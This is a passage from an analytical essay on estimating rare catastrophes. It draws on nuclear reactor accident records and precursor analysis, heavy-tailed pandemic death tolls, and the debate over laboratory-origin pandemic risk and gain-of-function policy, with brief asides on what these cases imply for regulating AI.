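Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They valued its ranking of accidents by importance but did not trust its absolute numbers. They could not tell whether the melt rate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty, which the summary gave as a factor of five either way. They found the data thin, the treatment of common causes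 inadequate, and some of the statistics wrong. They also noted that nobody can prove that a tree includes every path to an accident. They were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

Defenders of the study conceded part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12, but that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

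The concern about missing paths was justified. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of the non-negligible precursors at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

### What each accident changed

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, the reactor slowly lost coolant, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. It was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that WASH-1400 had ranked as important. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules neglected small leaks and human error. A similar incident at another plant in 1977 had ended safely. Regulators therefore learned little about the danger that they could not have known already, but the accident did persuade them to act.

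*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that plants acquired simulators of their own control rooms, plant-specific risk assessments and new emergency instructions. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and the NRC set up a programme to study accident precursors.

These reforms suited American reactors and could do little about the design of Soviet ones. The Chernobyl reactor was unstable at low power, where a rise in power tended to cause a further rise. Engineers had known of this danger since the 1950s, when an accident at EBR-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, led to the principle that a rise in power must always tend to slow the reaction. Chernobyl also had no full containment building. Afterwards, Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type, governments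 agreed to notify one another quickly of accidents that might cross borders, and in 1989 operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to share their experience. Countries with other designs could learn more from the accident about management and emergency planning than about hardware.

The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each began inside the plant and involved a single reactor, so they could not have shown what a tsunami would do. At Fukushima Daiichi, an earthquake cut the power lines, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The same tsunami flooded parts of Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres away, but one external power line survived and the staff kept the four reactors there under control. Designers have since looked for ways to remove decay heat for long periods without mains or generator power, and Japan replaced its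 nuclear regulator in 2012.

People had thought about this danger too. In the 1960s a General Electric executive argued that a natural disaster was the only credible cause of a meltdown, and in 1978 Lewis's group refused to dismiss earthquakes. But analysts had also listed many dangers that have never melted a core, which makes this foresight less impressive. The accidents helped to show which of the listed dangers were worth spending money to guard against.

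### Observed and calculated melt rates

By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for almost 15,000 reactor-years, enough for a rough estimate of how often reactor cores melt. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) counted four core-melt accidents, or one per 3,700 reactor-years. These were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland. The count excludes military and experimental reactors, and it includes Fukushima only once because a single event caused all three melts there.

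Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues cite a common definition that requires at least 1% of the core to melt. They count each Fukushima reactor separately but leave out Dumfries, which gives five melts. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any core damage and finds ten events by the end of 2021.

| What counts as an accident | Events | Reactor-years | One per |
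|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt at a power reactor, Fukushima counted once | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 |
| Core melt at a commercial reactor, Fukushima counted three times | 5 | about 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Any core damage, Fukushima counted once | 10 | over 19,000 | 1,900 |
| WASH-1400, by calculation | none | none | 20,000 |

The observed rates are five to eleven times the rate that Rasmussen's team calculated, which was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Chance alone does not easily explain the gap, because Rose and Sweeting's 95% interval runs from one melt in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548, which excludes the team's figure.

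But WASH-1400 covered American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was not one. Eastern Europe accounts for about 15% of the world's reactor-years (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*). If we exclude that region and count only Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the rate is two accidents in about 12,750 reactor-years, or one in 6,400. The interval runs from about one in 1,800 to one in 53,000, which includes WASH-1400's figure. So even after 15,000 reactor-years, whether experience contradicts the calculation depends on two or three decisions about what to count. International guidelines expect new plants to have a rate of one in 100,000, which is still outside the interval, but the older plants in the record did not have to meet it.

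Calculated accident rates are probably too low. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette note that many assessments have covered only failures that start inside the plant. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) attribute 95% of the risk to exogenous factors, and calculate that designs that dealt with these factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one every 300 years worldwide.

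Operating experience can't practically confirm the accident rates claimed for the newest reactor designs. According to *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a page by the anti-nuclear group WISE, the manufacturer Areva claimed one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for its EPR reactor. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 4.8 million reactor-years without core damage, or more than 10,000 years for a fleet the size of today's.

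### Did the accidents make reactors safer?

An average over sixty years hides any improvement. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimate that the chance of a core melt at American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, which they attribute to the repairs and lessons that followed. They infer this from precursor events, since one melt cannot show a trend. They also cite an NRC estimate of one melt per 435 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, about 46 times the rate in WASH-1400. That estimate is inflated because the NRC treated the melt at Three Mile Island as certain once the valve had stuck. Even so, WASH-1400 could have been badly wrong for the 1970s and become roughly right after the repairs.

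In *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), Rose and Sweeting found much less learning, reporting "few or no learning effects", depending on the database. The 16 incidents at power plants in a list from the *Guardian* newspaper showed no sign of improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. With a list of 99 accidents compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the accident rate fell from 1 per 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 per 250 in 2010.

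These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Sovacool's list includes any accident that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. A costly repair counts as much as a near-meltdown, so reforms aimed at core melts could succeed without changing the count much. The lists are also poor data. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes incident reports public for only 12 months, so Rose and Sweeting relied on a newspaper and a private collection. The United States has 54 accidents on the list, while the rate elsewhere would predict about 15. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants were less safe or American accidents were better reported.

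Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette measured severity in dollars. They collected 174 events, including some at mines and fuel factories and in transport, and concentrated on those that cost at least $20 million. The rate of such events per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped after Chernobyl and then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 a year, or about one a year worldwide. The median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest accidents became larger. The researchers suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island may have reduced moderate accidents but not extreme ones. However, better reporting of small events would also lower the median, and the data include only a handful of extreme accidents.

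Costs since 1980 have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 events. In the fitted model, the chance that an accident above the threshold costs more than x is

(x / $20 million)^(−0.55)

so about 28% of these accidents cost more than $200 million, 8% more than $2 billion and 2% more than $20 billion. Each time the cost rises tenfold, the chance falls only by a factor of about 3.5. Larger accidents therefore contribute more to the average loss than smaller ones, and without an upper limit the average is infinite. If Fukushima is about as bad as an accident can get, the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year worldwide. If the worst case is ten times larger, it is $5.5 billion.

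Insurers in 1957 had no record from which to set a price. Insurers now have a long record, but the right price still depends mainly on an assumption about an accident that has never happened. Estimates of how often the worst accidents recur are nearly as unstable. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette first estimated a 50% chance of another event as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". Their *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), which used 216 events, lengthened the period to between 60 and 150 years.

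### What the nuclear case shows about waiting

Nuclear power is a fair example of societies learning from catastrophes. Even after Chernobyl, investigators could establish what had happened, and hundreds of other reactors were still running and could benefit from the findings. Most of those reactors belong to one generation and a limited number of designs, so an improvement stayed useful for decades. At Beznau in Switzerland, for instance, the owners spent half a billion dollars on protected safety systems, and the calculated rate of core melts dropped sharply. Lessons about AI models may not stay useful for nearly as long, because the models change so quickly.

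But rules made before the accidents helped limit the harm. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped, although the core had melted badly. The AEC had required such buildings because of hypothetical accidents. If it had waited for a meltdown before requiring them, the first meltdown at a large American plant could have been far more harmful.

The early rules also had serious gaps. They focused on large pipe breaks and neglected small leaks. In the late 1960s, after experts realized that a molten core might breach the containment, the AEC shifted its research from how molten cores behave to how reliable emergency cooling was, reasoning that good enough cooling would make a meltdown implausible. An industry group said that a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

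A legislature could conclude from this that it can write useful safety rules before the first disaster but should expect to correct them. It is less clear whether AI regulators could do as well. Engineers in the 1950s understood how hot fuel behaves, and by the 1970s they could analyze a reactor as a set of pumps, valves and relays whose failures they had counted elsewhere. An AI model has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates.

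## What do pandemics show about rare and unprecedented harm?

Records of pandemics, epidemics that spread across much of the world, go back more than two thousand years, compared with about sixty for power-reactor accidents. Natural pandemics recur, but a handful of them caused most of the deaths, so a government that prepared for the average past death toll would probably prepare for too little.

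### What a heavy tail does to an average

The formula for nuclear accident costs is a Pareto distribution, a common model of heavy tails. Under this distribution, the chance that an event is larger than x is (m / x)^α, where m is the size of the smallest event counted. A lower α means a heavier tail.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every epidemic kills at least 1,000 people and the tail exponent α is 1.2. Half of epidemics then kill fewer than about 1,800 people, but the average death toll is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, or 6,000. The deadliest 0.1% each kill at least 316,000 people and average 1.9 million deaths. They contribute about 1,900 of the 6,000 expected deaths per epidemic, or about 32%.

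If one epidemic in 1,000 is of the worst kind, a record of 100 epidemics has a 90% chance (0.999^100) of containing none. The other epidemics average only about 4,100 deaths, so the average from such a record will typically be about a third too low. If the record does contain one, its average will be far too high, because one epidemic with 1.9 million deaths adds 19,000 to it. These errors cancel over many imaginary histories, but a government has only one history, and its average will be too low roughly four times in five.

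Estimates of average harm improve slowly as more data comes in. Halving the typical error takes four times as many observations for measurements such as people's heights, but 64 times as many when the tail exponent is 1.2. When the exponent is 1 or less, as for nuclear accident costs, the true average is infinite, so the average of the recorded harms never settles on a fixed value as the record grows.

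### Death tolls over 2,500 years

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for nearly 40% of all the deaths. Adding the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu of 1918 brings the share to almost three-quarters. Estimates for the Black Death range from 75 million to 200 million, and the average for all 72 epidemics ranges from 4 million to 5.8 million depending on which estimate is used.

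Above a threshold of 200,000 deaths, they estimated an exponent of about 0.62, which implies an infinite average. The average must be finite, because a pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so they set a limit of 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020. They used a formula that leaves ordinary death tolls almost unchanged but stretches the scale near the limit out to infinity, fitted the heavy-tailed curve to the stretched numbers, and converted the result back. This gave an expected death toll of 7 million, compared with 4.9 million from simply averaging the record. They call this corrected average a shadow mean because it includes possible events that are not in the data.

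Cirillo and Taleb tested whether errors in the historical record could explain the heavy tail. They made 10,000 copies of the data with every death toll shifted at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with up to seven epidemics removed, and the tail stayed heavy. But only 25 epidemics lie above their threshold, and the standard error they report is consistent with a tail exponent from about 0.4 to 1.7. They concede that with more data the average might be finite.

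The paper's table also shows how a record can understate a disaster that is still going on. It was finished in April 2020, so it lists COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths. A little over a year later, the official count was above 3.5 million.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same 72 death tolls with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the numbers follow a bell curve. This distribution also produces occasional very large values, but its average is finite. Corral drew 72 artificial death tolls from it, and they passed Cirillo and Taleb's graphical checks for an infinite average, as the real ones had. A power law, the form the Pareto distribution takes, did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics that killed more than about 350,000 people. Its estimated exponent also kept rising as he raised the minimum death toll,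 as would be expected if the data were log-normal.

Corral's objection is a good one, but even under his curve the historical average is too low. The values he reports imply an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic. More than half of that comes from impossible epidemics that kill more people than exist, but without them the average is still about 11 million, over twice the historical figure. The choice between the two curves greatly affects the estimated chance of an epidemic worse than the Black Death, but under either one, a planner who prepares for the average of past pandemics is underestimating the risk.

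Cirillo and Taleb object to comparing pandemics with car crashes or falls from ladders, which people often do to argue that the fear of disease is exaggerated. One fall from a ladder does not cause others, so the number of falls changes little from year to year. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) allows that someone can set the general statistics aside if they have a real reason to think a particular disease is different.

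### How often the severe ones come

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 to estimate the chance of a severe epidemic in any given year. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The Spanish flu, which they estimated killed 32 million people, had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. They left out ongoing epidemics, such as AIDS, and those that vaccines or drugs ended. Because of the second exclusion, they fitted their curve only to epidemics up to 1945, so it describes diseases that medicine did little to stop.

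The distribution of epidemic intensities seems to have kept the same shape for more than three centuries and across very different diseases. Its tail has an exponent of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. But the number of new epidemics a year varied ninefold, so Marani and colleagues let it change over time. On their curve, roughly one epidemic in 300 is as intense as the Spanish flu. Their results imply about three new epidemics a year around 1918 and fewer than one a year since 2000, which is why they estimate that an epidemic that intense has become less frequent.

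| Epidemic at least as intense as | Average interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, at its recorded death rate | 59 years | 55–64 |
| COVID-19, at eight times that rate | 209 years | 182–244 |
| Spanish flu, around 1918 | 91 years | 85–101 |
| Spanish flu, today | 400 years | 332–489 |
| Spanish flu, if new diseases emerge three times as often | 127 years | 115–141 |

The study's best-known figure, a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime, is based on the second row. Lockdowns and other measures reduced deaths, and Marani and colleagues assumed that the death rate would have been eight times higher without them, the upper end of what modellers had estimated for some countries. With COVID-19's actual death rate, the same formula gives 82%.

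The narrow intervals in the table leave out any doubt about the curve itself, because Marani and colleagues obtained them by shifting the historical intensities at random by up to 50%. The Spanish flu is the most intense event in their data, and one such event in 345 years is compatible with anything from one every 60 years to one every 14,000. Their estimate is more precise because they infer the frequency of the worst epidemics from that of smaller ones, which works only if the same curve fits both. Corral tested a different set of data, but his doubts about extrapolating a power law apply here too.

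The counts are also uncertain. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that changes in monitoring and reporting affect the number of epidemics on record, especially in the early centuries. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* covers more than 5,000 Chinese records, most of them from after 1400, and cautions that better documentation may explain part of the increase.

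In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their method to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, and estimated that one should occur on average within 12,000 years. It would be nearly a hundred times as intense as the Spanish flu. The historical record is decent evidence about pandemics like those of the last four centuries, but the estimate for one that severe is little more than an extrapolation.

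### Pandemics from laboratories

There is hardly any record of pandemics that started in a laboratory to extrapolate from. Many virologists suspect that the 1977 flu strain came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. The debate over how much to worry is mostly about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They do this to learn which natural strains to watch for and how to design vaccines.

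In 2012 two groups reported that they had adapted bird flu to spread between mammals. Some scientists thought such experiments were too dangerous, while others thought they were essential for preparedness. According to *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, the controversy "was never resolved". Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, reported that 22 virologists wanted to extend the work to a second bird flu, and that no international rules existed for deciding whether they should.

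In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby estimated the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic by multiplying the rate at which laboratory workers catch the pathogens they study by the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic. According to Daniel Rozell's summary, quoted in the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research*, the estimated risk was 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year for laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. One infection per 500 laboratory-years and a 5% to 60% chance of wide spread would give about that range.

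Data from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases gave a higher estimate, 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year. The gap between the two estimates is larger than it looks because a laboratory usually has several workers. With ten workers, the second estimate implies about 50 times as much risk per laboratory as the first. Both estimates use the same method, and they differ because they use different infection records.

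The virologist Ron Fouchier, who led one of the 2012 experiments, started from the same data in 2015 and concluded that his work would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the risk per laboratory was between 3 million and 33 million times higher.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk at an ordinary high-containment laboratory, while Fouchier estimated it for his own, which took special precautions. It is reasonable to account for those precautions, since an average over all laboratories probably overstates the risk at the best ones.

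The rest depends on how much each precaution reduces the risk and whether the precautions fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has seven precautions and each one stops nine accidents out of ten. If they fail independently, together they cut the risk by a factor of ten million, which is more than enough to lower an estimate of one pandemic in 10,000 years to one in 33 billion. But suppose that in one accident out of a thousand, a single mistake defeats all seven, perhaps because a worker doesn't notice an exposure and so never reports it. Then the precautions can't cut the risk by more than a factor of a thousand, and the estimate is about one pandemic in 10 million years. General Electric and the consultant who estimated how often reactor shutdowns fail disagreed over this same common-cause problem.

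The two sides can also disagree about which infections are relevant. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* found no infections among laboratory staff exposed to a flu virus of the type that caused the 1957 pandemic. That suggests a low risk, but the study was small and describes the risk of catching flu in a laboratory as unknown. It also notes that laboratory infections with SARS, which spreads similarly, are well documented. Someone who counts only flu will get a lower rate than someone who also counts SARS.

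Experience won't soon show which estimate is right. If a hundred laboratories did this work for 30 years without causing a pandemic, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 0.1% per laboratory-year, the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Confirming Fouchier's figure of one in 33 billion would take about 100 billion laboratory-years without a pandemic. That figure is hard to take literally anyway, since the chance that he overlooked something is far greater.

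A third estimate comes from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports it as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of a pandemic from an accident across all such American research. The paper doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Marani and colleagues put the chance of a natural epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu at 0.25% a year, so laboratories could add little to the natural risk or be the larger source of pandemics.

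Severity is even less certain than probability. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates of deaths ranged from 2 million to 1.4 billion, a 700-fold difference, while their estimates of the probability per laboratory-year varied only tenfold. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that even a moderate-sized programme would put many lives at risk under optimistic assumptions about accidents. They applied the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics, which allows scientists to endanger lives only if the benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method can provide them.

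### A ban that does not wait for an accident

The US government has now restricted this research without settling which estimate is right. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, called the policy the first explicit prohibition. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, supports the ban and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's.

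The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or more harmful. It prohibits funding for research that seeks or achieves one of them, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. If an outcome is only possible, an independent body must review the project first. An outcome counts as possible if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". It doesn't count if they think it is technically possible but highly unlikely.

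These tests concern what an experiment might create. They don't require an estimate of how often laboratories have accidents, so officials can apply them without choosing between Fouchier and his critics. The drawback is that a laboratory gets little credit for being unusually safe. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology made a related complaint in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. Even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

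The ban also has large gaps. It doesn't cover most purely computational work, or privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, although the government encourages those institutions to adopt similar oversight. Funding agencies have until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work continues until the new system is in place.

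A separate draft proposal from August 2026 would improve the records that Lipsitch and Fouchier argued over (NIH, 2026). Institutions that NIH supports would report confirmed or potential laboratory infections, losses of containment that could endanger the public, and every incident at the two highest biosafety levels. The draft would extend reporting to natural pathogens, whereas the current rules cover only research with engineered genetic material. Casper and colleagues want this kind of process rule for AI. To turn the reports into a rate, NIH would also need to know how many hours people had worked with the pathogens.

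### What SARS and MERS taught

COVID-19 had two recent precursors. SARS, which spread from China in 2002 and 2003, killed between 774 and 916 people, and MERS, which people can catch from camels, had killed 858 by early 2020. Both diseases are caused by coronaviruses, as COVID-19 is, and both had passed from animals to people, spread between people and crossed borders with travellers. But people with SARS or MERS mostly infected others once they were visibly ill, so hospitals and health officials could find and isolate them, whereas COVID-19 spread before people knew they had it.

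Neither disease appears in Cirillo and Taleb's data, because they counted only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths. That threshold is sensible for studying the tail, but it excludes the two most direct warnings of COVID-19. Estimating a probability from such precursors requires a different kind of calculation, which reactor regulators have developed. A health ministry can learn from the precursors without that calculation, by fixing whatever went wrong.

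South Korea changed its rules for handling outbreaks after 2015, when one traveller brought MERS back from the Middle East. The outbreak infected 186 people, most of them in hospitals, and killed 38. The government at first refused to say which hospitals had cases, so patients and visitors kept going to them. Afterwards, parliament gave health officials the power to trace contacts through phone and bank-card records and required them to publish where patients had been. Regulators also created a fast way to approve new tests in an emergency.

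Officials used these powers almost at once in 2020. In late January, when the country had four confirmed cases of COVID-19, they asked manufacturers to develop tests, and approved the first on 4 February. A large outbreak in Daegu pushed new cases to about 900 a day by the end of February. Testing and tracing helped bring them down to around 100 a day by mid-March, without a national lockdown. By the end of the year about 900 South Koreans had died of the disease, or 18 per million, compared with more than 1,000 per million in both Britain and the United States.

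Other places had warnings but did less in response. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, mostly in and around Toronto. Ontario then stockpiled tens of millions of protective masks but let most of them expire. British officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016 and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Much of the follow-up work was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived.

The comparison doesn't prove that South Korea did better because of MERS. New Zealand had no outbreak of SARS or MERS to learn from, and only 25 people died there of COVID-19 in 2020, largely because it closed its borders early. South Korea's land border was already closed, and its people readily wore masks. South Korean officials' reliance on laws and procedures that they had only because of MERS is stronger evidence that the earlier outbreak helped.

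South Korea was also lucky that the next threat was another coronavirus, for which the same measures worked. British planners had prepared mainly for flu, which usually spreads too fast for contact tracing to stop it. In March 2020 they gave up tracing contacts in the community, while South Korea was using tracing to bring its outbreak under control.

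## How can near-accidents be turned into a probability?

A reactor core melts only after something upsets the plant, the safety systems that should respond fail, and the crew doesn't restore them in time. Each of these steps happens far more often than the whole sequence, so a country that has never had a meltdown may have hundreds of upsets and dozens of failed pumps on record. The main reply to the argument for acting before any harm occurs relies on these events, called precursors. If engineers can work out how close each one came to disaster, they can estimate the rate of disasters before one has happened. Precursors also provide direct evidence of common-cause failures, whose frequency Rasmussen's team had to assume.

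The NRC has studied precursors in this way since the summer of 1979, when it set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Lewis's review group had recommended the idea the year before, and Three Mile Island made it urgent. For each precursor, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have led to core damage.

### From incident report to event tree

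The programme began with an unusual advantage, because American law already required nuclear plants to report every failure of a safety function and every departure from their licence conditions. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes compliance as "virtually absolute". The NRC keeps resident inspectors at each plant, so an operator who hid an event would probably be caught, and the penalties are severe.

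Most reports describe nothing dangerous, so analysts first screen them. For the first study, which covered 1969 to 1979, they read summaries of about 19,400 reports. They looked for cases such as two failures at once, a complete loss of outside power, or a safety system that did not work when needed. They kept 529 reports for detailed review and found that 169 of them, less than 1% of all the reports screened, described precursors.

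The analysts then placed each precursor on an event tree. They used standard trees for four kinds of upset: loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, loss of outside power, a small coolant leak, and a steam line break. They made a separate tree for each event that fitted none of these.

Every branch of a tree needs a probability, and the analysts took as many as they could from the reports. According to the NRC's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983), they weighted each of a system's failures at 0.1, 0.5 or 1, with lower weights for those the crew could have fixed quickly. They then added up the weights and divided by the number of times the system had been called on. Suppose a set of pumps failed four times in 2,200 attempts, and the crew could easily have fixed two of the failures. The four failures then count as 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2, and the failure probability is 1 in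 1,000. Where the reports contained too few failures, the analysts used estimates from WASH-1400 or other assessments.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses its main feedwater, the water that normally carries away its heat, once every five years. Auxiliary pumps should then take over, but they fail one time in 1,000. When they fail, the crew has a one in five chance of not restarting them in time. The last resort is to inject cooling water directly into the reactor, and that fails one time in ten. The core suffers damage only if all three defences fail, so the chance of damage after a loss of feedwater is

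1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/50,000

If a reactor loses feedwater once every five years, this path leads to core damage once in 250,000 reactor-years. No country could wait long enough to observe that rate. But a fleet of 100 reactors would lose feedwater about 200 times in ten years, and if crews tested the auxiliary pumps every month, the pumps would fail about 12 of the 12,000 tests. Engineers could therefore estimate the first two numbers from experience and would need judgment mainly for the last two.

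The analysts score an actual event by setting the probability of each failure that occurred to 1 and leaving the other branches at their usual probabilities. Even a system that worked during the event keeps its usual probability of failure, because it might have failed.

| What happened | What still had to go wrong | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feedwater lost, all else sound | Pumps fail, crew can't restart them, injection fails | 1 in 50,000 |
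| Feedwater lost, pumps failed | Crew can't restart them, injection fails | 1 in 50 |
| Feedwater lost, pumps failed, crew couldn't restart them | Injection fails | 1 in 10 |
| Test shows the pumps had been broken for a month | Feedwater lost that month, crew can't restart pumps, injection fails | 1 in 3,000 |

The last row is a different kind of precursor, because nothing disrupted the plant's operation. The chance of losing feedwater in any given month is 1 in 60, and if that had happened while the pumps were broken, the chance of core damage would have been 1 in 50. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 3,000. Strictly, the NRC counts only the increase over the usual risk for that month, but here the usual risk is negligible.

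### Adding up fractions of an accident

The simplest way to turn these scores into a rate is to treat each precursor as a fraction of an accident. If the conditional probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, and the fleet has run for T reactor-years, the estimated rate of core damage is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / T

An event that actually damages a core has a probability of 1 and counts as a whole accident.

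The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists every event with a score of at least 1 in 1,000, apart from Three Mile Island. Six of them happened in 1980 and 1981, and their scores add up to 0.021. About 70 American reactors were running at the time, so dividing by roughly 140 reactor-years gives a rate of 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Sattison reports a similar published estimate for those two years, 1.6 in 10,000, based on all 58 precursors.

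The estimate for 1969 to 1979, one core melt per 435 reactor-years, was about fourteen times as high as the later one. Precursors were about equally common per reactor in both periods, but those in the later period were less serious. Sattison attributes the improvement to more reliable systems, extra protective equipment and fewer cases in which one failure led to another.

### How much came from Three Mile Island?

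The study's original estimate was 1.7 to 4.5 in 1,000 reactor-years. About half of that value came from an actual accident, Three Mile Island, according to the preface enclosed with *Board Notification* (Purple, 1982). The NRC's list is consistent with this, since the accident has a score of 1 and the scores of the 41 other events from 1969 to 1979 add up to almost exactly 1.

Two of those 41 events account for most of their total. In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems, and the crew had to cool it with pumps meant for other purposes. The NRC gives this event a score of 0.4. In 1978 a power supply for instruments failed at Rancho Seco in California. The instruments wrongly showed that a steam generator had enough water, so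 the operators were slow to send more, and the generator boiled dry. That event scores 0.3.

Together with Three Mile Island, these two events make up about 85% of the total. The other 39 contribute the remaining 15%, or between 3 and 7 in 10,000 reactor-years. Minogue (1983), then head of the NRC's research office, compared the estimate without the three large events to published risk assessments in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*. The assessments averaged about 3 in 10,000, and he found the two "not inconsistent". He assumed that repairs had dealt with the causes of all three events. That is reasonable for those particular failures, but removing the three worst events will make any record look better, and new kinds of failure may replace the old ones.

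The half that did not come from Three Mile Island is a better test of whether precursors can give warning. Thirty-six of the 41 events happened before the accident, and their scores add up to about 0.95. An analyst who added them up in early 1979 would have concluded that about one meltdown should have been expected by then. WASH-1400's rate implied only about 0.02 meltdowns over the same few hundred reactor-years. Even if the precursor total was ten times too high, it was reason to doubt WASH-1400's estimate. Nobody added up the scores at the time, because the programme did not exist yet, and hindsight may have raised some of them. Still, this is the best evidence in the nuclear record that precursors can reveal a serious risk before the first disaster.

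### Thresholds, and the case of Davis-Besse

The NRC now counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. If the score is at least one in 1,000, the NRC calls the precursor significant and reports it to Congress.

For upsets, the threshold is often higher than one in a million. To count, an upset must be more dangerous than a loss of feedwater, or of the usual means of condensing steam, would be at the same plant with all its safety equipment working. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, and the reactor shut down with part of its outside power gone. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million. Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count.

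In the most recent significant precursor, at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, workers found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked out and eaten deep into the steel of the lid, though no upset had occurred. If the lid had given way, the reactor would have lost coolant through the hole. Emergency pumps would have injected water from a tank and, once that ran out, would have had to recirculate the water that collected in a sump below the reactor. But debris could have clogged the screens over the sump, and the high-pressure pumps might have broken down while recirculating.

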